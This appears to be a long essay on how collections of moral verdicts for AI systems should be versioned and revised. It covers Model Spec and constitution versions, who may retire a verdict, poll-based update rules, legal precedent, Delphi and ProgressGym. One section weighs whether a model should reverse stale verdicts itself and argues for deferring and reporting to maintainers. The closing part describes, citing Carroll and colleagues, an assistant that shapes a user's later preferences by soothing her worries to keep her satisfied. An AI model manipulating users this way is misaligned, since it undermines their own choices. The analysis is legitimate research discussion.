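OpenAI's Model Spec has the fuller public history. OpenAI publishes the text on GitHub and keeps every released version there, starting with the second, from 12 February 2025. The latest version's web address includes its date, 29 October 2026, so people can cite that exact text. Dated entries in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe four updates between September 2025 and August 2026. The August entry mentions that OpenAI removed outdated guidance for models that didn't yet reason before answering. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026)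 describes a rule that was probably an example of this guidance. The rule told earlier models to show their work on hard calculations, and it became unnecessary because newer models learn to do this in training.

Even with dated versions, it can be hard to see what changed. The October 2026 revision of the Model Spec rearranged the document around five values, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* has a section on new and retired parts. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz still had a separate document made to compare the old and new texts line by line. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found many passages moved or reworded piecemeal and judged the new version similar in substance to the old. Permanent case numbers would avoid much of this work for a collection of verdicts, because a maintainer could rearrange the collection without making an unchanged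 verdict look new.

Anthropic published its first constitution for its Claude models in May 2023 and a new one on 21 January 2026, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026) reports. The PDF edition, Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), is dated "January 2026". The web edition's address has no date, and the company calls the constitution a "living document", according to The Decoder. Anyone quoting it would therefore do better to cite the dated PDF, or at least note the day they read the web page.

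Models may not yet follow a new version of the rules. OpenAI says it usually writes the Model Spec for behaviour up to three months ahead, and that training may lag behind updates. Anthropic warns in *Claude's Constitution* that Claude may not always live up to the document. To interpret a model's answer, a user would need to know which version of the rules the developer trained it on and which version is current.

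The same problem affects measurements of progress. OpenAI has tested several generations of its models against the Model Spec and found that newer ones comply better. The company attributes most of the improvement to better training, but acknowledges that a small part comes from judging older models by rules written after their release. OpenAI could remove that part by also scoring each model against the version current at its release, which the archive makes possible for any model released since February 2025.

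## Who may declare a verdict outdated

Someone needs the authority to mark a verdict "superseded". If a dataset claims to record public opinion, a careful survey can show whether opinion has changed, but people must still decide whom to ask, how large a majority to require, and whether an AI system should act on the result. People can have three kinds of power over those choices: to propose a review, to decide on a change, or to veto a change that others want.

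### Maintainers, developers and experts

Dataset maintainers know the record best, including how many people answered, who they were and what instructions they received. They can correct the file the same day they decide a verdict is outdated. But the people whose opinions the file records didn't choose the maintainers, and the maintainers can't make anyone download the new version. They are most likely to err by doing nothing, because researchers finish a project and move on, or by rechecking only the verdicts they dislike.

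AI developers know how often users ask about a subject and which answers draw complaints. They have the most practical power, because they can ignore any dataset. But they may drop a verdict because it annoys customers, or keep one because retraining is expensive. Outsiders may learn little about such a decision, as happened when Jigsaw retrained the model behind Perspective.

Experts know facts that the public doesn't. If a verdict depends on which states have privacy laws, lawyers should say when it has expired. Experts have less claim to speak for the public on manners, and they may overestimate how many people share their outlook. Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares how judges decide cases with how developers shape AI systems, objects to the experts' role in the case repository of Feng and colleagues. It argues that experts narrow what everyone else gets to judge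 by choosing the features on which cases vary.

Meta set up its Oversight Board, an expert panel that includes lawyers, journalists and academics, to review decisions about posts on its platforms. Under the Board's charter, Meta must carry out a ruling on a particular post unless that would break the law, but it can decline the Board's advice on general policy. Under the charter, the Board's past decisions are "highly persuasive" when the facts and policies are similar, so the Board can depart from a decision without formally overruling it. This makes change easier, but it can leave people unsure whether the old decision still counts.

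### The public, polled or deliberating

A new poll is the best evidence of what a population now thinks, but noise, poor samples or misleading wording can distort it. Respondents can also only answer the question they are given, so they can't point out that the case needs rewriting or decide what should happen to the old verdict.

OpenAI has used polling to revise its Model Spec. In February 2025 it described pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. That August, its *Collective alignment* (2025) reported on a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide. They largely agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI adopted some changes where they didn't. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, it deferred other proposals drawn from the disagreements and set the rest aside on grounds of principle or feasibility.

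The public could therefore propose changes, but OpenAI made the final decision, even though it says that no single institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. It may have had good reasons, since a majority could favour something dangerous or impossible to build. A thousand people is also a small sample of the world. With 50 respondents in each of 20 countries, the margin of error for each country would be about 14 percentage points.

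Anthropic tried a different method in 2023. As Caputo recounts, about 1,000 people used Polis, a website where participants propose short statements and vote on one another's. This produced a "collective constitution" of 75 principles, about half of which overlapped with the company's own. Two groups of participants disagreed strongly on some points, such as whether AI should put the needs of marginalised communities first, and the majority's view prevailed. Caputo objects that a model trained on those principles would apply them to everyone, including people who had voted against them.

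A citizens' group that hears evidence and debates it would know more than people who answer a poll in 20 seconds, but it would no longer be typical of the public. In the Japanese trolley experiment, group discussion lowered support for the sacrifice. If a citizens' group replaced a crowd's quick verdict with a considered one, the difference might come from the discussion rather than from a change in the norm. The group would be more useful for setting the rules of revision, such as which population to poll.

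### Communities that edit their own verdicts

*Wikibench* (Kuo, Halfaker and colleagues, 2024) let Wikipedia volunteers build a dataset for testing AI tools that look for vandalism. The volunteers judge whether each edit in the dataset damaged the article and whether the editor meant well.

Each volunteer has an individual label that nobody else can change. The first volunteer's choice also becomes the entry's shared "primary" label, which anyone may then change. The software doesn't set this label by majority vote, because Wikipedia's editors prefer to settle disputes by discussion. When someone changes the primary label, earlier labellers get a notification and can object on a discussion page.

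In a one-week trial, 12 volunteers labelled 757 edits. While arguing over an edit that added links to an article already full of them, they found that they disagreed about what "damaging" meant. They rewrote the definition so that an edit that makes an article neither better nor worse counts as not damaging. Poll respondents couldn't have fixed the question this way. The volunteers also learned from one another. One saw nothing wrong with a picture of a Southeast Asian coffee until a volunteer from Singapore pointed out a copyright problem.

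Kuo and colleagues then looked at 33 edits whose new labels differed from those of an older system, in which a single volunteer had labelled each edit. Five other Wikipedia volunteers discussed these edits without seeing either set of labels, and tended to agree with the new set. This suggests that the new labels reflect the views of active volunteers, though not necessarily those of Wikipedia's readers.

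The procedure has weaknesses. About 43% of the edits had a label from only one person, so many "consensus" labels reflected a single opinion. One participant worried that newcomers might follow the "big guys". A shared label that anyone can change could flip back and forth, so a moral repository that copied this design would need a clear version history.

Who judged the edits also affected which of two vandalism detectors scored higher. The newer detector beat the older one when its developers tested it against volunteers' past behaviour, counting an edit as bad if someone had undone it. On the 757 labelled edits, the older detector did better, scoring 0.84 to the newer one's 0.79, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Volunteers undo edits for many reasons, including personal quarrels, so their behaviour is an unreliable guide to what they think is right.

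In *PolicyCraft*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested a system that helps a community see when its rules no longer match its opinions. Students in two university courses used it to write rules on the use of generative AI. They voted on whether specific cases should be allowed, and separately recorded how the current rule applied to each case. If the majority vote contradicted the rule, an alert suggested editing the rule. No alert appeared if most voters were unsure. Nobody could edit a case after it was posted, so all votes on it referred to the same text.

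A repository could use the same kind of alert to compare stored verdicts with new votes. The alert would need a minimum number of votes, because otherwise chance majorities on close cases would keep setting it off.

The system's case features seem to have helped the students agree, since students randomly assigned to a version without them reached less consensus. The students voted on the finished rules, but here too someone else made the final decision, as the instructors refined the most popular rules into official policy. The trial lasted only three days, and two of the researchers taught the courses, so it provides little evidence about whether a community would keep its rules up to date for years without such supervision.

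### Why a model shouldn't overrule

A language model may detect that two verdicts conflict, or that many users object to one. But it has no authority over the collection, and its information about current opinion may be years old. Lower federal courts in the United States are in a similar position. They are not allowed to disregard a precedent because they expect a higher court to overrule it, a practice called anticipatory overruling.

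The US Supreme Court stated the rule on who may declare a precedent outdated in *Rodriguez de Quijas et al. v. Shearson/American Express, Inc* (1989). Investors who had lost money on securities sued their broker, although they had agreed to take disputes to arbitration, a private alternative to a trial. Under a 1953 precedent, *Wilko v. Swan*, such an agreement couldn't keep claims under the Securities Act of 1933 out of court. The trial judge followed *Wilko*, but the appeals court refused to, reasoning that later Supreme Court decisions had made *Wilko* obsolete.

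The Supreme Court agreed that *Wilko* was wrong and overruled it by five votes to four, but said that the appeals court should have followed it. If a precedent applies directly, a lower court must follow it even when later decisions have rejected its reasoning, and leave the overruling to the Supreme Court. The appeals court had predicted the outcome correctly but lacked the authority to abandon the precedent itself. Justice Stevens, who dissented, listed seven trial courts that had also abandoned *Wilko*. Until the Supreme Court ruled, an investor's right to a trial could depend on which judge heard the case.

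In the case that reached the US Supreme Court as *State Oil Co. v. Khan* (1997), the appeals court followed a Supreme Court precedent it disagreed with. Barkat Khan leased a gas station from State Oil. If he charged more than the company's suggested price, he had to hand over the excess, and he argued that this was illegal price fixing. Under *Albrecht v. Herald Co.* (1968), a supplier that set a maximum resale price automatically broke the law. Judge Richard Posner, writing for the court, called *Albrecht* "unsound when decided" and noted that Khan would lose under a more flexible test. The court still applied *Albrecht* and ruled in Khan's favour.

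The Supreme Court unanimously overruled *Albrecht* but said that the appeals court had been right to follow it. The justices quoted Posner's criticism at length to explain why the precedent was wrong. The appeals court had used its power to propose a change and left the decision to the justices.

A model that consults a repository and suspects that a verdict is stale should still give the user the verdict, along with its date and a note that opinion may have changed. It should also send the maintainer a report that identifies the verdict, the reason for the suspicion and the answer the model would otherwise have given. The model should defer in this way only when the verdict directly covers the user's situation. If the facts differ in a way that matters, it can explain why the verdict doesn't apply.

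An example with invented figures shows why it makes sense for a model to report verdicts it suspects are stale rather than reverse them. Suppose 50 of 1,000 verdicts are stale, and a model detects 80% of those but also wrongly suspects 10% of the sound ones. It would flag 40 stale verdicts and 95 sound ones. If it reversed them all, the number of wrong verdicts would rise from 50 to 105. If it reported them instead, a maintainer could poll 50 people about each of the 135 for roughly £310 in wages and correct the stale ones. Reversing every flagged verdict would reduce the number of wrong verdicts only if the model wrongly suspected fewer than about 4% of the sound ones.

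Real models may be better or worse than this, but their errors probably aren't random. Most of the models that Daryani and colleagues tested, for example, leaned towards self-expression values. If such a model could discard verdicts, it might skew a whole collection in one direction, and researchers who later trained models on it could mistake the result for public opinion.

### The case for letting the model act

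Maintainers could not review every doubt raised by a model that may have millions of conversations a day, but they would need only one poll per verdict, even if the model doubted it a thousand times. If a model flagged 1% of the 292,000 rules in Social Chemistry 101, polling 50 people on each flagged rule would cost about £6,800 in wages. A company could afford that, though a university team whose grant has ended might not.

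Another objection is delay. *Wilko* stood for 36 years and *Albrecht* for 29. The US Supreme Court noted that no other case had squarely presented *Albrecht*'s question in all that time. A maintainer doesn't have to wait for a suitable case and could finish a poll in days. The objection is much stronger when nobody maintains the collection any more. Posner could expect a higher court to consider his criticism, but a model's report to an abandoned project would go unread, and the model would defer to the old verdict indefinitely. In that case, the developer should either take over the reviews or stop treating the verdicts as binding.

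The most serious objection is that people suffer harm while they wait. In *Khan*, the justices noted that *Albrecht* might hurt consumers by preventing suppliers from capping the prices of dealers with local monopolies. The precedent was meant to protect independent dealers, but it had led many suppliers to take over distribution and eliminate them. Following a stale moral verdict could also do harm, for instance by persuading someone to tolerate treatment that most people now consider abusive.

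Whether to discard a flagged verdict before review depends on how likely it is to be stale, and on how much harm following a stale verdict does compared with discarding a sound one. A long wait for review doesn't in itself justify discarding first, because a wrongly discarded verdict also does more harm the longer it takes to restore. In the example above, 95 of the 135 flagged verdicts are sound and 40 are stale, so discarding before review makes sense only if following a stale verdict does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as discarding a sound one.

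That is unlikely for table manners but could easily be true for advice about abuse or infection. For subjects like these, maintainers could give the model a narrow power to suspend a verdict. The model would mark the verdict as under review and give basic safety advice, but wouldn't add a new verdict to the repository. A maintainer would have to confirm or lift the suspension within a few days.

### When one group moves and another doesn't

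Suppose that in 2020, 70% of both younger and older adults thought it was rude to phone a friend without texting first. By 2026, the share has fallen to 30% among younger adults but is still 70% among older adults. If younger adults are 40% of the population, 54% of people still call it rude, and the verdict stands. A panel in which younger adults made up 60% would put the figure at 46% and overturn the verdict, so whoever chooses the panel would in effect decide whether the verdict is outdated.

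A maintainer should choose which population to survey before seeing any results, normally the one that gave the original verdict. A single verdict for everyone would still mislead many users, so it would be better to add a figure for each group alongside the overall one. The system could then tell someone who wants to phone a 25-year-old friend what younger adults think. Separate figures could also help when political parties diverge. They work less well if a maintainer divides people into many small groups, because chance differences between the groups will start to look like disagreements.

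Separate figures for each group don't resolve a conflict over how one group should treat another. A dataset might contain the verdict that it's kind to push a stranger's wheelchair without asking. If most wheelchair users came to object while everyone else still approved, the results of a general poll would hardly change, because wheelchair users are a small minority. Yet they know best what the act is like for the person in the chair. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, whom Kuo and colleagues quote in their paper on PolicyCraft, argued that people affected by a rule should be able to take part in changing it. Taking part could mean anything from a right to be heard to complete control.

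Caputo argues that majority approval isn't enough when basic rights are at stake. He wants AI systems to have higher-order principles that protect minorities, much as constitutional rights limit what a majority can do. He also wants public deliberation to serve as a check on how models apply stored cases to new ones, similar to Congress's power to correct courts. If Congress disagrees with how a court has extended earlier decisions, it can pass a law to overturn the result, except on constitutional questions, and courts then reason from that correction.

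This is a good argument for giving someone authority over the model, but it bears more on how to extend old verdicts than on when to retire them. In Caputo's scheme, cases on which people agree become "fixed points" for later reasoning. The idea comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose three examples from American law were *Brown v. Board of Education*, *Roe v. Wade* and affirmative action. Caputo concedes that *Roe* turned out not to be fixed, and the Supreme Court has since ruled against affirmative action in university admissions too. A repository built on fixed points would therefore still need someone with the power to revise them.

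A veto could protect a minority from a change that harms it, but it also preserves old verdicts that harm other people. If five groups each had a veto, and each had an independent 80% chance of accepting a change, all five would accept it only about a third of the time. No group should be able to veto a finding about public opinion. If most people still approve of pushing the wheelchair, the dataset should record that, whether or not they are right. Wheelchair users have a stronger claim to stop an AI system from recommending the act, because the recommendation would affect how strangers treat them.

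With that distinction between recording a verdict and acting on it, the powers could be divided as follows:

| Who | Can propose | Can decide | Can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A review of any verdict it suspects | Nothing | Use of a dangerous verdict, for a few days |
| Maintainer | Reviews, including random checks | Whether a poll met the agreed standard, and the verdict's new status | A change based on a faulty poll |
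| Polled public | Nothing beyond the question asked | What the record says about current opinion | Nothing |
| Citizens' group | Changes to the revision rules | Which population counts and how large a majority a change needs | Changes to those rules by the maintainer alone |
| Affected community | Reviews, new cases and better wording | Verdicts on its own internal customs | Advice to treat its members in ways most of them reject |
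| Experts | Reviews after a change in law or medicine | Whether a legal or medical premise still holds | Use of a verdict with a false premise |
| Developer | Reviews based on complaints | Whether its own product follows the verdict | Any use in its own product |

This arrangement would be too expensive for a small research dataset, where a maintainer and a yearly poll might have to be enough. It would also depend on the developer's cooperation, because no maintainer or citizens' group can force a company to use a verdict. At a minimum, a developer should publish which current verdicts it has set aside and why, so that users can tell whether an answer reflects public opinion or the company's own judgment.

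## Following lasting change without chasing passing opinion

Whoever has authority over a verdict must also decide how far opinion has to move before the verdict changes. A rule that reacts to every poll will change verdicts in response to noise and passing moods, while a very cautious rule will keep verdicts most people have abandoned. American opinion on same-sex relationships is a good test because it moved a long way in one direction and has recently moved partway back.

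### A trend that turned

In 1996, 27% of Americans thought same-sex marriage should be legal. According to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026), support reached 71% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 65% by May 2026. The share who consider gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable rose from 40% in 2001 to 71% in 2022 and is now 62%.

Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux (2026) report in *Support for same-sex marriage hits lowest point in years* that Gallup interviewed 1,001 adults for the latest poll, with a sampling error of plus or minus four percentage points. The difference between two polls of that size has a margin of error of nearly six points. The six-point fall in support for same-sex marriage only just exceeds that margin, while the nine-point fall in moral acceptance clearly does. Still, nine points is probably an overestimate, because the fall is measured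 from the highest reading in the series, which is usually high partly by chance.

Some of the decline is very likely real. Support for same-sex marriage has fallen every year since 2023, and if opinion had stayed the same, four polls would have only a 1 in 24 chance of coming out in falling order. PRRI's *Support for LGBTQ Rights in 2026* (2026) reports a similar decline in support for laws that protect gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender people from discrimination, from 80% in 2022 to 68%.

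Most of the fall in Gallup's figures came from Republicans. Their support for same-sex marriage dropped from 55% in 2022 to 37%, and their moral acceptance of gay or lesbian relations by 21 points to 35%. Democrats hardly moved. Gallup's figures for independents fell six points on marriage and eight on moral acceptance, although Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux describe them, like Democrats, as largely stable. If independents are 40% of adults and Republicans 30%, independents account for about a third of the fall in acceptance. In PRRI's data, the drop among independents was almost as large as the drop among Republicans.

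Gallup's June 2026 figures on other moral issues are harder to interpret. The Miami Herald reports that five of 20 behaviours became significantly less acceptable in one year. Acceptance of having a baby outside marriage fell nine points to 58%, gambling fell from 63% to 57%, sex between teenagers from 41% to 35%, and cloning animals from 34% to 27%. Acceptance of birth control fell to 83%; the Baptist Standard's *Gallup poll reveals Americans' views on moral issues* gives 90% for 2025.

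Chance alone would produce about one significant change among 20 behaviours. But the same 1,001 people answered every question, so a slightly stricter sample could have lowered several results at once. The Death Penalty Information Center's *New Poll Shows More Americans View the Death Penalty as Morally Unacceptable* (2026) reports that acceptance of the death penalty also fell by four points, so a simple conservative turn doesn't explain the pattern. Gallup reports that in one year, acceptance of divorce fell 14 points among independents and rose 12 among Republicans. The margin of error on a one-year change is about ten points for a group that makes up a third of the sample, so it would be unwise to revise a verdict on divorce before the next poll.

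Nobody yet knows whether the decline in acceptance of same-sex relationships will last. Gallup's *Same-Sex Relations, Marriage Still Supported by Most in U.S.* (2024) predicts that acceptance will start growing again at some point in the coming decades if young adults stay more supportive than their elders. Moral argument theory also predicts a long-run rise. Neither forecast gives a date, so two more years of decline don't refute them. A dataset maintainer therefore needs a rule that works whether or not the decline lasts.

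### Three update rules on the same polls

Suppose a maintainer opened a repository in 2022 with the verdict that gay or lesbian relations are morally acceptable, and checked it against Gallup's poll every year. One rule requires two-thirds support in the latest poll. Another requires two-thirds support in the average of the last three polls, or of all polls since 2022 if there are fewer than three. Under the third, a two-threshold rule, the maintainer adopts a verdict at 67% support and withdraws it only if support falls below 50%. Under each rule, the repository marks the question "disputed" when support is too low for a verdict.

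| Year | Say it is acceptable | Latest poll | Average of up to three polls | Two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 71% | Acceptable | Acceptable (71%) | Acceptable |
| 2023 | 64% | Disputed | Acceptable (67.5%) | Acceptable |
| 2024 | 64% | Disputed | Disputed (66.3%) | Acceptable |
| 2025 | 64% | Disputed | Disputed (64%) | Acceptable |
| 2026 | 62% | Disputed | Disputed (63.3%) | Acceptable |

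Under the latest-poll rule, the verdict flips after one year, though more than six in ten Americans still agree with the old one. The flip depends heavily on the threshold the maintainer chose. If true support were exactly at the threshold, each new poll would have an even chance of falling on the opposite side from the last, and the verdict would change every other year on average.

Averaging delays the flip by only a year, and then a third of a percentage point changes the verdict. An average reduces noise but doesn't help much when opinion settles near the threshold.

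Under the two-threshold rule, the repository keeps the verdict throughout and would withdraw it only if acceptance fell another 13 points. Retest noise and sampling error are very unlikely to shift the result of a 1,000-person poll by 17 points, the gap between the thresholds. That gap is too narrow for panels of 50 raters, because two such panels can differ by up to 19 points through sampling alone. The thresholds should therefore be further apart for smaller panels.

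This stability makes the verdict depend on when the record began. If the maintainer had opened the repository in 2023, no poll would have reached 67%, and the question would have been disputed from the start. Two repositories with the same rule and the same 2026 poll would therefore have different verdicts.

The rule also gives too much influence to a single poll that overstates support by chance. If true support is 64% and the standard error is two points, a single poll has about a 7% chance of showing 67% or more. Over ten annual polls, the chance that at least one does so is about 50%, and the verdict would then stay in place for years. Requiring two successive polls at 67% or more reduces the ten-year chance to about 4%.

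### What caution costs when opinion really moves

Suppose acceptance fell by three points a year from 71%, and the fall was real. The latest-poll rule would mark the question disputed after two years, at 65%. The averaging rule would do so after three years. The two-threshold rule would keep the label "acceptable" until the eighth year, when acceptance reached 47%.

If the verdict is only meant to reflect what most people think, it changes on time, because the majority disappears in the same year. But for several years before that, the repository would return the same confident verdict while support for it fell. Storing the share of raters who chose each answer would let users see the decline before the verdict changed.

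Averaging does more harm after a sudden change. If support dropped from 71% to 40% and stayed there, the two-threshold rule would change the verdict at the first poll below 50%. If the maintainer applied that rule to a three-poll average instead, the average would be 60.7%, then 50.3%, then 40%, so the old verdict would remain for two extra years. This delay matters most when a new fact has changed people's minds, as an epidemic might.

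The two-threshold rule is slowest to adopt a new verdict. In 1996, 68% of Americans said same-sex marriage should not be legal, enough for the rule to adopt that verdict. The rule would have withdrawn it by 2011, when support for legalisation first passed 50%. In 2016, a year after the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide, support was 61%, still too low for the rule to adopt the opposite verdict. The question would therefore have stayed disputed for at least five years while most people favoured legalisation.

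Under a bare-majority rule, the repository would have adopted the new verdict much sooner, but it might have published the change, withdrawn it and published it again. Support first reached a majority in 2011, the next two readings were slightly lower, and support has stayed above 50% only since late 2012.

For everyday manners, a delay of a few years usually does little harm, so the two-threshold rule seems the best default. It is less suitable for verdicts about how to treat a group of people, because a long wait for 67% support denies that group the benefit of a change most people already favor. For those questions, a maintainer could set the thresholds closer together and pay for larger polls so that noise doesn't flip the verdict.

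### Evolving standards of decency

American judges have faced a similar problem with the constitutional ban on "cruel and unusual punishments". In *Trop v. Dulles* (1958), the US Supreme Court heard the case of a soldier who had lost his citizenship for deserting in wartime. Chief Justice Earl Warren, writing for four of the nine justices, said the ban takes its meaning from "the evolving standards of decency that mark the progress of a maturing society." A punishment that was acceptable in 1791 could therefore become unconstitutional without a change in the text.

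Under later cases, judges detect a change by counting the states whose laws reject the punishment and looking at which way state laws are changing. They then judge for themselves whether the punishment is justified.

In 1989, when only two states with the death penalty exempted people with intellectual disabilities, the Court allowed their execution. By 2002, 18 of the 38 states with the death penalty exempted them, and the Court reversed its position in *Atkins v. Virginia*. Although 18 was slightly less than half, the majority opinion put more weight on "the consistency of the direction of change" than on the number of states. Many states had added exemptions and none had removed one.

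*Roper v. Simmons* (2005) extended this reasoning to people who were under 18 when they committed their crimes. Only five states had abandoned the juvenile death penalty since the Court approved it in 1989, a much slower change than the one before *Atkins*. The majority still considered the change significant because no state had reinstated the penalty.

Justice Antonin Scalia objected in *Atkins* that 47% of the relevant states is not a consensus. He added that when nearly every state starts on one side, any change has to be towards the other. The laws were also recent, so states had had little time to find out whether they regretted them. The point about the direction of change applies to stored verdicts too. If a collection begins with near-unanimous agreement, the first few changes will all be in the same direction, so a maintainer can infer little from them about where opinion will end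 up.

Critics also call the test a ratchet because states can no longer use a punishment once the Court bans it, which makes a later return of support harder to detect. A legislature can still show that support by passing a law in defiance, as Florida did in 2023 when it authorised the death penalty for raping a child, which the Court had ruled out in 2008. A dataset maintainer can avoid the ratchet by continuing to poll people about verdicts that seem settled.

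The direction test works better for laws than for polls. Changing a law requires a legislative majority, so laws rarely change by accident, but poll results change every year. Gallup's acceptance series rose strongly from 2001 to 2022 and fell from 2022 to 2026, so someone could also get whichever answer they wanted by choosing the period. A maintainer should therefore fix the period in advance and use direction to decide when to poll again rather than to overrule a verdict.

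### The living instrument

The European Court of Human Rights calls the European Convention on Human Rights a "living instrument", which judges must interpret in the light of present-day conditions. The phrase comes from *Tyrer v. United Kingdom* (1978). A court on the Isle of Man had sentenced a 15-year-old boy to three strokes of the birch for assault, and the European Court had to decide whether this was degrading punishment.

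Most people on the island seemed to support birching. The Court ruled against it anyway, relying partly on standards of punishment commonly accepted across the Convention's member states. It remarked that people might favour birching as a deterrent precisely because it was degrading. The choice of population helped to decide the case, since a poll of the island alone would have supported the old verdict.

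As in *Atkins*, the direction of change can matter more than the number of countries that have changed. In *Goodwin v. United Kingdom* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights required legal recognition for a transgender woman, after rejecting similar claims several times since 1986. European countries still had no common approach, but the judges gave more weight to a continuing international trend. The Court was more cautious in *Schalk and Kopf v. Austria* (2010), when only six of 47 member states allowed same-sex marriage. It found no consensus and did not require Austria to do so.

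One objection is that governments agreed to a treaty in the 1950s and never consented to the obligations judges have since found in it. The Court accepts some limits. In *Johnston v. Ireland* (1986), it refused to derive a right to divorce because the drafters had deliberately left one out. Another objection is that judges can find the consensus they want by choosing which countries and trends to count. The opposite worry is that a minority may have to wait for its rights until enough countries approve, although human rights are supposed to protect people from unsympathetic majorities.

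That last objection also applies to *Trop*. Both doctrines use evidence of what people accept to decide what the law should forbid. An AI system does something similar if it uses a collection of moral verdicts to advise people.

### A record of opinion and a guide to conduct

A record of what people think should show both rises and falls in approval. If acceptance of gay relations fell to 45%, an accurate record would have to include that. But a guide to what is right need not change its advice, because only people's approval of those relations would have changed.

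In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) argue that Delphi, the model trained on 1.7 million stored verdicts, confuses describing moral beliefs with prescribing behavior. Its creators called it a model of descriptive ethics, meaning an account of what people believe. But Talat and colleagues consider any answer such as "it's wrong" prescriptive, whatever the creators intended, because it tells the user how to behave.

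Talat and colleagues then object to averaging moral opinions. In 1907 Francis Galton reported on a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess came very close to the true weight. Averaging worked because the ox had a weight that anyone could check. The paper calls it a category error to treat morality the same way. It points out that most people in parts of Europe hold prejudices against Roma, and that a model trained on those opinions could present discrimination as correct.

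Talat and colleagues propose debate as an alternative to averaging opinions. Slavery and the persecution of gay people lost support because dissenters challenged what most people believed. A model that answers with past majority opinion gives users nobody to argue with or hold responsible, which Talat and colleagues call "populism without democracy".

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021, revised 2022), the Delphi team says it aims only to describe moral common sense, and concedes that conclusions about how people ought to act would take further arguments. The team defends learning from many people's judgments by arguing that the alternative would have scientists build their own moral principles into the system. It also borrows a method from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to look for common patterns in many people's judgments of particular cases. Those patterns might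 lead towards moral truth, if there is such a thing, and would describe shared beliefs either way.

Jiang and colleagues concede that a crowd can share a prejudice. Rawls later argued that ethics has to "work from both ends", with general principles of justice and judgments about cases correcting each other. To try this, the team tested Delphi on 8,094 statements that combined 213 social identities with rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Delphi failed to affirm the right in 1.3% of them. After the team retrained it with added judgments on users' queries, many about race, gender and other identities, the figure fell to 0.7%.

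In that test, the researchers counted every denial of a right as an error, regardless of whether most people agreed with it. So even the Delphi team didn't judge everything by popular opinion. They also say that Delphi is not ready to serve as an authority on everyday conduct.

Talat and colleagues seem right to object to the answers, but they are too harsh on the data. A system that says "It's rude" is giving advice, but it could use the same record to give a description instead: "most of the American crowd workers asked in 2020 called this rude." They also offer no procedure for retiring a verdict. Debate can change people's minds, but a dataset's maintainer still needs to find out when that has happened.

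A system that does give advice would also need principles that polls can't change, like the protections for minorities that Caputo proposes. Most etiquette involves no such principle, so the advice can follow the record.

### Judging by what later generations will think

Another possibility is to anticipate future moral views. Rice, in *Judicial Moral Prophecy*, argues that judges should try to avoid rulings that later generations will find abhorrent. Judges already condemn their predecessors' worst decisions, and no one now excuses those decisions on the grounds that they were carefully reasoned. Rice thinks it is inconsistent for judges to draw moral lessons from the past but refuse to ask how later generations will see their own rulings.

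The main example is Justice John Marshall Harlan's dissent in *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the case in which the Supreme Court upheld racial segregation. Harlan predicted that the ruling would prove as pernicious as *Dred Scott*, the 1857 decision that denied citizenship to Black Americans. Rice also recalls an 1865 Senate debate about a bust of Roger Taney, the chief justice who wrote *Dred Scott*. Supporters of the bust praised Taney's legal mind. Senator Charles Sumner replied that Taney would be "hooted down the page of history", and few people would now disagree.

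Under Rice's proposal, judges need to work out only what their society will come to abhor, not what true morality requires. They don't have to assume that history moves steadily towards justice. They also don't need evidence of a trend, because *Plessy* took decades to become infamous. The legal scholar Jack Balkin disagrees and argues that judges should do their work scrupulously and leave the future to the people who will live in it.

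These examples make foresight look easier than it probably is, because people remember Harlan and Sumner for having been right and forget the many confident predictions that fail. Rice concedes that politicians' claims about which side history will favour almost perfectly match their current politics, and cites scholars who expect future shame over practices as different as abortion and the death penalty. An observer in 2022 could have extended the upward trend in Gallup's acceptance figures and expected about three-quarters of Americans to accept gay relations by now.

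A forecast also doesn't belong in a record of present opinion. A maintainer could use one as a reason to review a verdict, or to make a system more careful with advice that could seriously harm someone if the forecast came true. A lone dissenting judge may reasonably make a forecast without evidence of a trend, because the judge's opinion binds nobody. But a maintainer who did the same could replace any verdict with a personal conviction and present it as a forecast.

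In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) try to make the problem measurable. They worry that AI systems trained on today's preferences will entrench today's moral mistakes. They collected texts from the 13th to the 21st century and trained two language models on each century's texts to stand in for people of that time. They then scored each model's values on 19 dimensions, using questions about moral dilemmas and worldviews.

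An AI system then moves through the centuries and faces three tasks:

- *Follow*: keep its values close to those of the current century.
- *Predict*: use what it has seen so far to get close to the values of later centuries.
- *Coevolve*: influence the simulated people while learning from them, and leave them closer to the values that later centuries actually held.

Follow corresponds to a repository that is updated as opinion changes, and Predict corresponds to Rice's proposal. Coevolve adds the feedback loop between a model and its users.

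Qiu and colleagues compared systems that retrain on each century's preferences with systems that extend past trends. With one common training method, simple retraining had the best Predict score, at 31.7, against 31.3 for extending a straight line and 30.1 for extending a curve. With another method, extending a curve did best. The researchers call the results exploratory and say the simulated people reflect historical values only to a limited extent. Over 99% of the text is in English, and each step covers a hundred years, so the results are of little use for judging a four-year dip in a poll.

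The scoring also treats later values as better without establishing that they are, which is what a moral guide most needs to do. Qiu and colleagues avoid assuming a direction for moral progress, but the Predict score rewards closeness to later values and gives extra weight to the most distant ones. Applied to Gallup's series, the same principle would treat the opinions of 2026 as progress over those of 2022.

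### When a system shapes the opinions it follows

All these approaches become harder if the AI system changes what people think. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem for a single user. In one example, Alice asks an assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, then one day asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant has to favour either her earlier request or her later one. If it has spent months soothing her worries about her health because that kept her satisfied, it has also helped create the later preference.

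Standard training methods score actions against one fixed set of preferences. Carroll and colleagues let preferences change over time, partly in response to what the system does, and ask which version of a person's preferences to score against.

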